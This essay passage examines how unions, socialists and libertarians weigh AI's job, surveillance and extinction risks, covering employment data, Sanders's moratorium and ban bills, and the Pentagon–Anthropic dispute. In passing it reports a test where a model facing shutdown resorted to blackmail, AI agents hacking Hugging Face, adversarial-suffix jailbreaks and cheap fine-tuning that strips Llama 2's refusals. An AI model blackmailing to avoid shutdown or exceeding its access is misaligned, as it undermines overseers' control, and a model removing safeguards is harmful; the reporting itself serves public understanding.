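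Electricians and other building workers are already gaining from AI. *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that data centres accounted for all the growth in American nonresidential construction spending in July 2026. An electricians' local in Northern Virginia has taken on hundreds of apprentices, and a coalition of 14 construction unions announced a partnership with OpenAI in March. But unions of nurses, professors and flight attendants support a national pause on data-centre construction, according to *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026).

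In June, Eleanor Mueller of Semafor asked Shuler whether the AFL-CIO would support such a pause, and she said "No." A federation that includes both nurses and electricians can agree on rules for how employers use AI much more easily than on whether anyone should build it. Its lack of support for halting AI may therefore reflect a split among its members as much as a judgement that AI isn't dangerous.

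### Why a union ranks the risks this way

Union members elect their leaders and pay dues for protection at work. American law also requires unions to fairly represent everyone they bargain for. Members would probably, and justifiably, vote out a leader who spent their dues on preventing extinction while they lost shifts to a scheduling program.

Unions also focus on the workplace because bargaining is their main tool. American employers must generally bargain over pay, hours and working conditions, but a union has no right to bargain over what another company builds. Nurses, for example, can negotiate over how their hospital uses a model but have no say in how OpenAI trained it. At its June convention, the AFL-CIO resolved to seek required bargaining over technological change, according to North Shore AFL-CIO's *A Summary of Resolutions Passed at the 30th AFL-CIO Convention*. Only about one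 in ten American workers belongs to a union, so the federation would still need state laws to protect the rest.

Unions are also used to dealing with harms they can document. When an employer fires someone because of a faulty score, the union can give an arbitrator a name, a date and a record, but it can't file a grievance about a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet.

Finally, unions distrust forecasts that come from employers and the companies that sell to them. In a 2026 resolution, the Washington State Labor Council complains that technology billionaires promise better lives from tools that are often "unproven and flawed". AFSCME, which represents government workers, says in *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (2026) that many officials use AI as an excuse to cut jobs and services when budgets are short. A union that accepts AI layoffs as inevitable concedes the main point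 before negotiations begin. The Communications Workers of America said in 2023 that it would not accept that such layoffs are inevitable.

This distrust is selective, though. Axios' *15 million workers vs. Big Tech's AI rush* (2025) noted that when the AFL-CIO launched its principles, it warned of the mass job losses that many AI leaders had predicted. Shuler's April speech relied on a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI could displace about 7 percent of American workers within ten years. Dario Amodei has predicted both mass unemployment among office workers and a serious chance of catastrophe, but unions mainly repeat the warnings about jobs. They have some reason to do so, because companies that sell automation can see what their customers are buying but have no experience of human extinction to draw on.

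### Monitoring and automated discipline

Unions' best-supported complaints are about algorithmic management, in which software does part of a manager's job, such as assigning tasks, measuring speed or issuing warnings. In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a survey of more than 6,000 firms in six member countries. About 90 percent of the American firms used at least one such tool. The OECD counted ordinary scheduling and tracking programs, so the figure covers automated management in general, whether or not it involves AI.

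Most of the evidence on injuries comes from Amazon's warehouses, where software tracks each worker's pace. In December 2024, the majority staff of a Senate committee chaired by Sanders reported that these warehouses recorded over 30 percent more injuries in 2023 than the industry average. The staff also obtained internal Amazon studies that linked faster work to more injuries. Amazon disputed the report and said it had later found one of those studies invalid.

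The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of software, because a foreman with a stopwatch could set the same quotas, and handling heavy parcels injures people at any pace. But software can time thousands of workers at once, all day, at little cost, which a foreman can't do.

Automated scoring can also be unfair in ways that its buyers may not notice. Nicolle Pillion answers patients' calls at the health company Kaiser Permanente, which uses a program to rate her empathy. She told Johnson that she has struggled with the program because her voice is hoarse.

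Shuler's most shocking example is the hardest to verify. In the National Press Club's account of her speech, an algorithm denied a new assignment to an Amazon worker with back pain, who then died on the job. In Broadband Breakfast's account, an AI system told a worker who felt ill to keep working or risk being fired, and the worker died. The two accounts may describe the same death, but neither gives a name or a date. Neither shows whether different software or a human manager would have saved the worker.

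*New Polling*, the AFL-CIO's report on its own survey, also reports that only 7 percent of working respondents said their employer had disclosed how or when AI monitored them, while 70 percent said it had not. These figures show that workers lack information, but they don't show how many workers AI is monitoring. An employer that doesn't use AI for monitoring has nothing to disclose, and only about half of those surveyed said their employers used AI at all.

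David Binder Research conducted the survey for the federation in mid-April. Shuler spoke of more than 1,200 workers, but People's World describes the sample as 1,164 registered voters, including extra union members. In the survey, 95 percent supported a proposal to "require a human to be the final decision-maker" on matters affecting individual workers' employment. That wording mentions no drawback, such as slower hiring, and few people would choose to let a machine decide. A separate AFL-CIO poll with Data for Progress found that 79 percent wanted meaningful human oversight, according to The School Leader's *Voters Demand AI Guardrails and Trust Labor to Lead*. That is still a large majority, so the evidence of broad support for human oversight doesn't depend on the first poll's wording.

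The survey gives less support to the federation's claim that people "overwhelmingly trust unions" to deliver these protections. Only 38 percent of voters rated unions positively on the issue. Unions came first because even fewer trusted Democrats (17 percent), Republicans (10 percent) or employers (6 percent).

### How many jobs has AI destroyed?

The evidence on employment is much more mixed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used monthly records from the payroll company ADP to study occupations highly exposed to AI, such as software engineering and customer service. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in these occupations fell by 16 percent relative to less exposed ones, while it held steady for experienced workers. The decline was concentrated in occupations where AI does the work instead of helping people do it.

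The figure is relative, so it would be the same if exposed jobs stayed level and other jobs for young people grew by 19 percent. Technology firms shrinking after a hiring boom could also explain it, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar pattern when they left those firms out. They also controlled for shocks that affected a whole company.

In 2025 the Harvard economists Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger studied résumés and vacancies at about 285,000 American firms. Firms that had advertised for people to integrate generative AI then employed fewer juniors than other firms, mainly because they hired fewer rather than fired more. Firms that adopt AI early may differ from others in ways the data don't capture. Still, Irwin and Brown (2026) suggest in *1m+ missing jobs* that AI's effect on the whole American economy may also come through slower hiring.

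If many young people couldn't find work, we might expect unemployment to rise among new graduates. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in government survey data for June to August 2026, compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. The result was the same when they included people who wanted a job but aren't counted in the official unemployment rate.

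The two findings can both be right. A graduate who can't find a programming job and works in a café instead is worse off but still employed. Most graduates never planned to enter the worst-affected occupations, so a steep fall there might not show up in the average. Yale's Budget Lab, which looks for effects across the economy, found no clear link between AI use and employment in October, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

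Attempts to count the lost jobs directly differ by more than a factor of 20. The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon had YouGov ask 1,250 American workers in summer 2026 whether they had lost a job "due to AI" since 2023. About 3 percent said yes, and about 9 percent reported a promotion or other advancement related to AI, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). Applied to the 163 million American workers that Shuler cites, 3 percent is about 5 million people. But *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 corporate job cuts attributed to AI since May 2023.

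Workers may blame AI for cuts that had other causes. Employers may leave AI out of their explanations to avoid angering staff, or mention it to impress investors. Neither count includes jobs that companies never advertised because of AI, which may be the most common way AI leaves someone without a job.

The forecast in Shuler's speech, seven percent of 163 million, is about 11 million people, or 1.1 million a year over ten years. American employers lay off or dismiss roughly 20 million people in an ordinary year, and most of them find other work. An extra 1.1 million a year would hurt badly if they all came from the same few occupations, but the great majority of people would still have work.

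In March 2026, 70 percent of Americans polled by Quinnipiac University (2026) said AI would probably reduce the number of jobs, up from 56 percent a year earlier. Union leaders who talk about mass job loss are reflecting their members' beliefs, though the data so far show clear damage only to some young workers in some occupations.

### Who pays for automation?

In a March statement for *The Workers First AI Summit* (2026), Shuler complained that few discussions of AI centre on working people. Her criticism fits the AI safety field's main bills, though she didn't single out the field. A company could comply with SB 53, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's leaked draft and still replace its whole customer service department without paying for any retraining. Slowing AI down would give displaced workers more time to adjust, but it wouldn't determine who supports them in the meantime.

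Supporters of these bills can reply that other laws can deal with other harms, as the organisers of the UK's AI summit did about bias. In both cases, that helps only if somebody passes those laws.

Some people who warn about extinction have also made economic proposals. In 2025 Amodei suggested a "token tax" that would take perhaps 3 percent of AI companies' revenue from their models and redistribute it. On $100 billion of revenue, the tax would raise $3 billion, or about $270 for each of the 11 million displaced workers in Shuler's speech. Replacing their wages would require a much higher tax or a much larger industry.

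In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), AI safety researchers Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and colleagues argue that workers' loss of bargaining power could itself lead to humanity's loss of control, even if no AI rebels or disobeys. Companies need staff and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so those who run these institutions have to take people's wishes into account. If AI can do the work more cheaply, institutions will depend less on people. Each replacement may look sensible to the employer who makes it, and people with less economic power will find it harder to win laws that would stop the process.

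If AI could do part of their work, workers would lose leverage well before they all lost their jobs. Suppose a strike stops production worth $10 million a day. If the employer can use AI to keep 80 percent of that production going, the strike costs only $2 million a day, and the union can win much less by threatening one.

Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens' work and taxes, and many of them treat their people badly. Norway is an exception, and it had strong unions and a well-established democracy before it found oil. Oil is an imperfect precedent for AI, but if the comparison holds, it is a reason to strengthen workers' rights before AI replaces much of the workforce, because they will be harder to win afterwards.

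The argument assumes that AI will eventually replace most human work, and the employment data so far show nothing close to that. People without jobs can also have political influence through voting, as pensioners do. But the argument still gives safety advocates their own reason to care about labour rights, and some have begun signing joint letters with unions because of it. Phillips wants organised labour and state regulation to confront AI's dangers in a "pincer movement".

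Even a strong union would have trouble on its own holding back gradual replacement, because an employer that keeps its staff may lose business to one that doesn't. Union contracts would offer almost no protection if an AI escaped from a lab before most employers had installed it.

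## Is the danger the machine or its owners?

Unions mostly fight over how employers use AI. Socialists ask who owns it, and many think ownership explains most of its danger. This view has led some of them to dismiss the extinction warnings and others to believe them.

### The argument in three steps

The first step in the argument is that technology takes the form its owners need. According to The Nation (2024), car executives coined the word "automation" in the 1940s to help fight newly unionised workers. Their machines didn't always make the work more efficient, but they often changed a job enough that the union contract no longer covered it. The historian David Noble described a similar case in machine tools in his 1984 book *Forces of Production*. Engineers could automate a lathe by recording a skilled machinist's movements and playing them back, or by having someone in an office write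 a program. American industry chose the program, and Noble thought managers liked it partly because it took control away from the shop floor.

OpenAI's stated goal fits this pattern. Its charter defines AGI as a system that outperforms humans at "most economically valuable work". In his book *Obsolete*, which Jacobin reviewed in September 2026, Garrison Lovely concludes that such a machine's real product would be labour.

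The second step is that competition forces owners to deploy AI whatever the risk. The economists Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas describe one version of this, the "AI layoff trap", which Third Bit's *When the Algorithm Comes for You* summarises. A firm that replaces a worker keeps all the savings, but the worker's lost spending hurts every firm in the market. Suppose each replacement saves the firm $20,000 and costs the market $30,000 in lost profits. With 20 firms, each bears $1,500 of the loss, so the firm that replaces the worker gains $18,500. If all 20 do the same, each saves $20,000 but loses $30,000. A firm that refuses while the other 19 go ahead does even worse, because it loses $28,500 and saves nothing.

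These figures are invented, and the trap exists only if displaced workers can't find similar pay elsewhere. But a lab has the same kind of incentive to release a dangerous model, because it keeps the revenue while everybody shares the risk. Its shareholders can't lose more than they invested, however much a disaster harms other people.

The third step is that talk of a machine escaping control hides the people who direct it. "The problem here is people," said Nathalie Maréchal, a technology policy researcher at Northeastern University, on Bender and Hanna's podcast. She pointed out that nobody who debates nuclear weapons treats the bombs as if they had agency. The AI Now Institute similarly complains that people who predict either doom or utopia credit technology with "almost divine agency".

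Critics who blame AI's owners are right about responsibility, but that doesn't explain what goes wrong. If a factory boiler explodes, the owner who skipped the inspection is to blame, but somebody still has to find out why the metal failed. OpenAI's managers chose to run the agents that hacked Hugging Face, but they didn't tell the agents to hack it.

### One theory, two conclusions

Phillips reports that after Coxon resigned, Richard Seymour called AI risk "100 percent bullshit" and a public relations game. Jacobin's *Don't Believe the Hype — or Doom — About AI*, from December 2025, gives a structural reason for such suspicion. It quotes Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, as saying that the venture capital business model "needs to be understood as requiring hype". Venture investors lose money on most start-ups and rely on a few enormous successes, so founders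 have to promise something enormous. Socialists on this side see predictions of extinction as another such promise. They think these predictions also excuse capital, because if the machine is the danger, its owners can present themselves as the people trying to contain it.

Lovely drew the opposite conclusion in "Can Humanity Survive AI?", his January 2024 cover story for Jacobin. He wrote that the left had been "conspicuously quiet" about the possibility that AI could kill everyone, and argued that the pursuit of profit makes that outcome more likely. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, told him that intentions don't particularly matter when competition is this intense. Markus Anderljung of the think tank GovAI wrote to Lovely that anyone worried about capitalism today should worry more about an economy run largely by AI systems trained to maximise profit.

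Some of Lovely's left-wing friends tell him that capitalism is the real misaligned superintelligence. In Obsolete's *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, he replies that this is "not exactly reassuring". People who believe that companies will poison rivers to pursue a narrow goal have little reason to rule out software doing something similar. AI also looks worse in one respect, because companies need employees, who can refuse an order or go public, as Coxon did.

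Other socialists have since joined Lovely. In July 2025 Jacobin's *AI-Driven Worker Displacement Is a Serious Threat* said that calling the grand predictions hype is a normal reaction to fear, as is emotional detachment. Nick Couldry, who studies the power of technology companies, went further in Jacobin's *The Real AI Misalignment Problem Is Capitalism* (2026). He wrote that the fears behind that autumn's resignations "were not hype", and that the labs' behaviour was a symptom of the disease of capitalism.

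Both sides agree that AI's owners want profit and will take risks to get it. They disagree mainly about whether AI can become as powerful as its owners hope, which is a technical question that no one can answer with a theory of capitalism.

### Does AI have to work to do harm?

Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer, in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, argue that the left spends too much effort debunking AI hype, which they define as a promise that a tool can do something it can't. They write that eliminating all the hype would solve hardly any problems, because the trouble lies in what powerful people use AI for.

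Blix and Glimmer's clearest example is wages. An employer who wants to hold down pay needs workers to believe they are replaceable, and a mediocre substitute may be enough to convince them. They compare AI to IKEA furniture and fast fashion, which took over much of the market by being cheap rather than good. A licensed therapist, for instance, might end up supervising ten chat windows at once.

They also argue that errors can be useful to the people in charge. Under a programme called "Catch and Revoke", the US State Department used AI to scan social media posts and cancel the visas of foreigners whose speech it disliked. The software will wrongly flag some people, but unpredictable mistakes help if the aim is to frighten people into silence, because everyone thinks they could be next.

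This makes the left's critique much less vulnerable to progress in AI, since Blix and Glimmer don't have to deny that the models are improving. But capability still matters. Cheap furniture sells because it works for a while. The LPE Project, a network of left-wing legal scholars, notes that some companies that claimed to have replaced workers with AI later quietly rehired them or hired gig workers instead. Blix and Glimmer would predict the switch to gig workers, but the rehiring suggests that the threat fades when the tool is bad enough.

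Hype can also do damage directly. In a September article in Jacobin, Branko Marcetic blames exaggerated claims for encouraging the use of AI in war and health care before it was ready.

Nuno Teles makes a related case about pay in Jacobin's *AI Isn’t Coming for Our Jobs. It’s Coming for Our Wages* (2026). He thinks AI may create more jobs than it destroys in the short term, while bosses use it to make work less skilled and worse paid. But he rejects Luddism, which Blix and Glimmer admire, and thinks AI could remove drudgery if workers and the public controlled it.

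Blix and Glimmer don't believe that current models plot or scheme. But if exposing a sales pitch isn't enough to protect workers from AI, it also doesn't show that AI can't escape control.

### Bernie Sanders and superintelligence

Sanders combines the socialist case against AI's owners with the fear of extinction. On 25 March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to stop new data centre construction until Congress passes safeguards. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a release from his office, described it as a pause "to ensure the safety of humanity". At the launch he called AI "literally an existential threat" and complained that Democratic leaders weren't taking it seriously enough, according to NOTUS's *Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez Want to Halt Data Center Production*.

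Ocasio-Cortez made a different argument for the same policy. In her office's June announcement, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), she began with immigration agents using AI to watch Americans and with sexual deepfakes of women and children. People could therefore support the bill whether or not they expected superintelligence.

On 29 April Sanders hosted his panel on AI as an existential threat. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) lists the speakers as Max Tegmark of MIT, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, Zeng Yi of a Beijing safety institute, and Xue Lan, who chairs China's national AI governance expert committee. Sanders compared the industry to "a runaway train with no brakes". Krueger said he would be surprised if superintelligence took 20 years, and that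 people would then struggle to get even the basic resources for survival. Zeng disagreed and hoped that a superintelligence could be altruistic. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) points out that Sanders also broke with both parties' habit of treating AI as a race against China by inviting Chinese researchers.

Five days later Bender, Hanna and Maréchal played clips of the panel on the podcast. They think superintelligence is imaginary, and they also objected on political grounds. Hanna complained that Sanders mentioned jobs and data centres only in passing. A press conference Sanders gave with labour leaders a few weeks earlier had impressed Maréchal, and she could not understand why someone so good on labour had accepted "this nonsense". She suspected that progressives in Washington were treating effective altruists as friends because both groups saw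 the tech right as an enemy, and because effective altruists were paying for election campaigns, fellowships and think tanks.

Bender attacked the comparison with nuclear treaties, in which governments make promises about their own weapons. A treaty on AI would require governments to restrain private companies. That is harder, but governments have done it under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets international inspectors visit privately owned chemical plants.

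Bender had a better point about one of Tegmark's stories. He told the audience that an AI facing shutdown had found evidence of an executive's affair in the company's email and threatened to reveal it. She called this "interactive fiction". Anthropic had invented the company, the executive and the affair for a test, and Tegmark didn't say so in the clip. The test showed that a model could choose blackmail without anyone suggesting it, but not how often a model would do so in a real office. The July attack on Hugging Face, by contrast, involved real computers.

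Sanders used that attack in his essay *Pause AI Development NOW* (3 September 2026). He opened with messages the agents had sent one another, including "We should obey collective" and "Sacrifice final now". The lines are eerie, but without their context readers can't tell much about why the agents wrote them.

Sanders and Greg Casar released the text of their bill to ban superintelligence on 23 September. It defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would write safety rules and approve advanced systems before release, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Several lab employees, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill. In early December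 Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency" and that he would "rather be safe than sorry".

Sanders's record doesn't support the complaint that worry about extinction has replaced his older concerns. Between the panel and the September bill, he proposed that the public own half of the largest AI companies. Giella (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* that he also warned about jobs, privacy, democracy and children's emotional well-being in his December speech.

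### Why data centres became the target

Most people will never see a model being trained, but a data centre is built in a particular place and needs permission, so opponents can ask a county board to refuse it. Giella reports that in November voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres, and that Gallup found 70 percent of Americans oppose having an AI data centre built in their area. Sanders called the votes "an unmistakable message".

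The voters' reasons are less clear. People can vote against a data centre because of its noise, its water use or their electricity bills, without having an opinion on superintelligence. The 47 measures also weren't a random sample, since they were probably more common in places where opponents were already organised. About two in three Americans told Politico's pollsters that there was at least a "moderate" risk of advanced AI destroying humanity, but that doesn't show that this fear decided the local votes.

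Stopping construction would also be a crude way to prevent superintelligence. Labs could keep using the data centres they have, get more from the same chips, or build abroad. A moratorium would still make it harder to expand, and it could give Congress a reason to pass a law, since construction couldn't resume until it did. Among those hurt would be the electricians and builders whose unions oppose a pause. Phillips warns the left against treating these workers as class traitors.

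### Is the problem profit or rivalry?

The labs' accounts of why they race strongly support the claim about competition. On 6 September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that researchers were becoming less able to monitor models by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Yet he called for a slower pace on AI that improves itself and stopped short of calling for a halt, because such AI "is the only way to remain at the AI frontier". Couldry quotes this in Jacobin as proof of the problem. According to Sanders's Senate office, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had both said earlier in the year that they would support slowing down if others did too.

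Google's response to ChatGPT shows that competition can change how a company behaves even when its owners stay the same. As Lovely describes in Jacobin, Google declared a "code red", changed how much risk it would accept and released its own chatbot, Bard, although employees had called it "a pathological liar".

OpenAI's structure was meant to resist such pressure. A nonprofit board controlled the company and had a legal duty to humanity instead of investors. In November 2023 the board fired Sam Altman. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, offered jobs to all of OpenAI's staff, and most of them threatened to accept unless he returned. The staff were also about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman was back within a week, and most of the directors who had removed him left. The episode shows that a board's legal powers give it little control when staff and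 investors can go elsewhere. It doesn't show investors overruling a safety decision, because the board seems to have acted out of distrust of Altman rather than an immediate safety concern.

Competition doesn't always push companies to release a model, though. In late September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release. Couldry acknowledges this but doubts a company would do the same under greater pressure, such as just before a stock market listing. He may be right, but "whatever the risk" is too strong.

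These examples are better evidence of rivalry than of greed. One lab developer told Lovely that the people in charge mostly think AI will make money obsolete. They pursue profit to raise funds, the developer said, and their investors then demand more profit. Pachocki's reason for continuing would apply equally to a government laboratory that feared falling behind another country.

### Would public ownership remove the danger?

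The bill Sanders introduced in June would use a one-time tax to move half the shares of the largest AI companies into a public fund worth $7 trillion. He told NPR that if the companies wanted to do something harmful, the public's representatives would say, "sorry, you can't do that". About seven in ten Americans supported the idea in a June survey, according to Fortune (2026).

There is a good economic argument for it. In the layoff example, each firm ignores 95 percent of the damage it does because that damage falls on the other 19. An owner with half of every firm would bear half the damage, and a public owner should also care about people who own nothing. Such an owner would have less reason to let one lab take a risk just to beat another.

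But the fund would also give the public a reason to keep AI growing. Its $7 trillion would be about $20,000 for every American. If a pause cut the companies' value by a third, the fund would lose nearly $7,000 per person, and politicians might hesitate to tell voters that. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* raises a different worry, that the plan would give a few officials a great deal of power.

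States race to develop AI too. China's government announced in 2017 that it wanted the country to lead the world in AI by 2030. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Governments can be reckless even without shareholders. In 1979 a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax that killed at least 66 people. The laboratory was part of a secret weapons programme that broke a treaty the Soviet Union had signed, and officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

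Socialists can reply that the Soviet Union shows the danger of secretive states, not of democratic ownership. In Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* (2026), Peter Dorman acknowledges that government control is usually far from democratic, and that Trump has also floated federal stakes in AI companies. The administration that used AI to cancel visas would have been in office when the fund began. Dorman therefore prefers purpose trusts, separate owners that would each have to run AI for a stated public purpose.

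Such trusts could remove investors' demands for profit, but they wouldn't necessarily stop competition. A trust devoted to curing disease could still want the most powerful model, and its researchers could still leave for a rival. OpenAI's nonprofit board also had a public purpose.

Changing who owns AI would not solve the technical problem either. A public laboratory using today's training methods would be no better than a private company at telling whether its models had learned the intended goals, and the models' chain of thought would be just as unreliable.

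The best socialist answer is that ownership determines what happens after someone finds a problem like this. A private lab that stops for two years may lose its customers and staff, while a public one could keep paying its researchers to work on the problem. Dorman adds that a public owner could make companies give regulators the information they need in real time, instead of leaving outsiders to catch up. This would be an advantage, but only if the government is willing to wait and other countries wait too. Sanders doesn't rely on public ownership alone, since his September bill would ban superintelligence even at companies half owned by the public.

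## Would the remedy be worse than the danger?

Libertarians worry about who would enforce a ban on superintelligence. The Daily Economy's *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind* opens with a blunt version of this fear: "Artificial intelligence will not destroy us. But fear-driven regulation might."

Libertarians argue that strict control of AI would need a state powerful enough to be dangerous itself, and that it would leave fewer people able to study AI and defend against it. They also point out that earlier predictions of doom failed. Evidence that AI might kill everyone doesn't refute the first two arguments.

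### What a ban would take

The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Senator Bernie Sanders's office describes an agency that would monitor frontier AI "at all stages of the lifecycle", supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Penalties would include a "corporate death penalty" for companies that broke the rules, and prison sentences that the summary compares to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The United States would use agreements and export controls to extend the ban abroad.

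Matthew Petti argued in Reason on 22 September that controls like these would keep AI in the hands of "an unaccountable monopoly". His main example is *AI 2027*, a pair of scenarios by Daniel Kokotajlo and other forecasters. In the happier one, the US government puts all the labs under presidential control and pushes China into accepting international control of advanced computers. The story ends with a world government run by a benevolent AI, which Petti finds dystopian. Kokotajlo and his co-authors said they were not recommending this path and did not endorse many of the choices in it. But even people who had thought hard about avoiding catastrophe found it difficult to imagine success without a huge concentration of power, which gives his objection some support.

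Enforcement would not require much surveillance at first. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, housed in buildings that use as much electricity as a city, and only a few companies make those chips. Inspectors could monitor these buildings without monitoring people's personal computers. International inspectors already visit nuclear plants, and this has not required a world government.

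The difficulty grows as training becomes more efficient. Suppose a forbidden model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, and methods become three times as efficient each year. After five years, training it would take about 4 × 10²³ operations, less than half a percent of the original number, so a permanent ban would have to cover smaller and smaller computers. In a 2019 paper, "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Nick Bostrom considered what it would take to survive a technology that let almost anyone destroy civilisation. One of his answers was to make everybody wear a tag with cameras and microphones. He was exploring the idea, not recommending it, but libertarians can fairly say that a permanent ban leads in this direction, though a pause of two or three years does not.

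Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* suggests that campaigners might convince Washington that AI is both the key to humanity's future and too dangerous to leave to private companies. The government might then decide to build superintelligence itself.

But leaving AI unregulated could also produce an overbearing state. Rulers have always needed soldiers and police officers, who sometimes refuse to shoot. AI that obeys every order would remove this check, and a government could acquire it even if no safety law were passed. Critics who fear that AI rules would give the state too much power therefore have to compare two dangerous futures, and they often assume that the one without new rules carries no danger.

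### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US government has already used coercion against an AI company. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company's terms barred customers from using Claude to kill without human control or for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that on 24 February Hegseth gave Dario Amodei three days to accept such a term, and that Anthropic refused a day before the deadline.

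On 27 February Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with it, according to Xinhua's *U.S. judge rules Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic unlawful* (2026). President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that the government usually reserves the supply-chain risk label for foreign adversaries. Duffy, in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, calls the statement "a power play aimed at destroying the company".

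Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it and calling Hegseth's action "arbitrary and capricious". According to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*, she held that the administration had punished constitutionally protected speech.

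A month later the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). That designation rested on a 2018 law about technology that threatens national security, which covers the risk that somebody may "sabotage" a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt its use. The majority said that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The company and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether their contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation already under way abroad. The majority concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably doubt whether Claude would work when needed. They rejected the free speech claim because, in their view, the Pentagon had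 acted over a contract term, not over Anthropic's support for AI regulation.

An army has good reason not to depend on software that may refuse a task, but the Pentagon could have ended its contract with Anthropic and bought another model. Anthropic argues in its rehearing petition that the D.C. Circuit's ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even when nobody shows that a contractor meant harm (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. The full court may still overturn the ruling. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to rehear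 the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The dispute supports the libertarians' fear of official discretion. The Pentagon applied a law about sabotage to an American company that had openly stated its terms. An official who could refuse a licence to sell any frontier model would have much more power, and could use it to settle an unrelated quarrel. In June, the same administration used export controls to force Claude Fable 5 off the market. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, an October post for Cato, Londono (2026) argues that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits, and that setting some is as urgent as regulating the companies.

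The Pentagon's punishment of Anthropic is much weaker evidence against safety laws. The Pentagon acted even though Congress had passed no licensing system, chip monitoring or ban, and it punished the company for placing too many restrictions on its model. Jennifer Huddleston, writing for the Cato Institute in April, argued that Congress should settle the questions about surveillance and autonomous weapons. A licensing law could similarly list the only grounds for refusing a model and let a court check whether they apply. This makes the kind of court review in Anthropic's leaked bill easier to defend, but not the bill's very high bar for blocking a model.

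### Who gets to study powerful models?

Petti thinks a ban on uncontrolled research would deprive the public of knowledge about AI and of tools to defend against its misuse. Mark Zuckerberg made a similar argument about superintelligence when he wrote that the safest course is to "distribute it widely and give every person the ability to direct it", as Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI Superintelligence* reports.

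The practical dispute is about open-weight models. In July 2026, after the Trump administration considered limits on them, Nvidia organised an open letter defending them. OpenAI and Google signed within days, but Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, did not. Mike Masnick complained at Techdirt that Anthropic claimed to oppose a ban while wanting "to ban everything that makes them good". The companies on both sides have commercial interests in the outcome, since Nvidia makes chips for people who run their own models and Anthropic loses customers to free ones.

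Research from 2023 shows both why openness helps and why it is risky. Andy Zou and colleagues used open models to calculate strings of odd characters that, when added to a forbidden request, made the models answer it. The same strings often worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard, and occasionally on Claude. The calculation requires access to a model's internal numbers, so outsiders could not have done it this way with closed models alone. The researchers warned the companies about the flaw, which affected products used by millions of people, before publishing. But a criminal could have used the same method to find the flaw and exploit it in secret.

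In the same year, Simon Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 retraining Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model, which Meta had trained to refuse dangerous requests. Their version refused only about 1 percent of such requests, and Meta could not have switched it off. Britain's Internet Watch Foundation also reported in 2023 that offenders were using downloadable image models to make sexual images of children. This harm is certain, and adding safeguards later would not recall the copies people already have.

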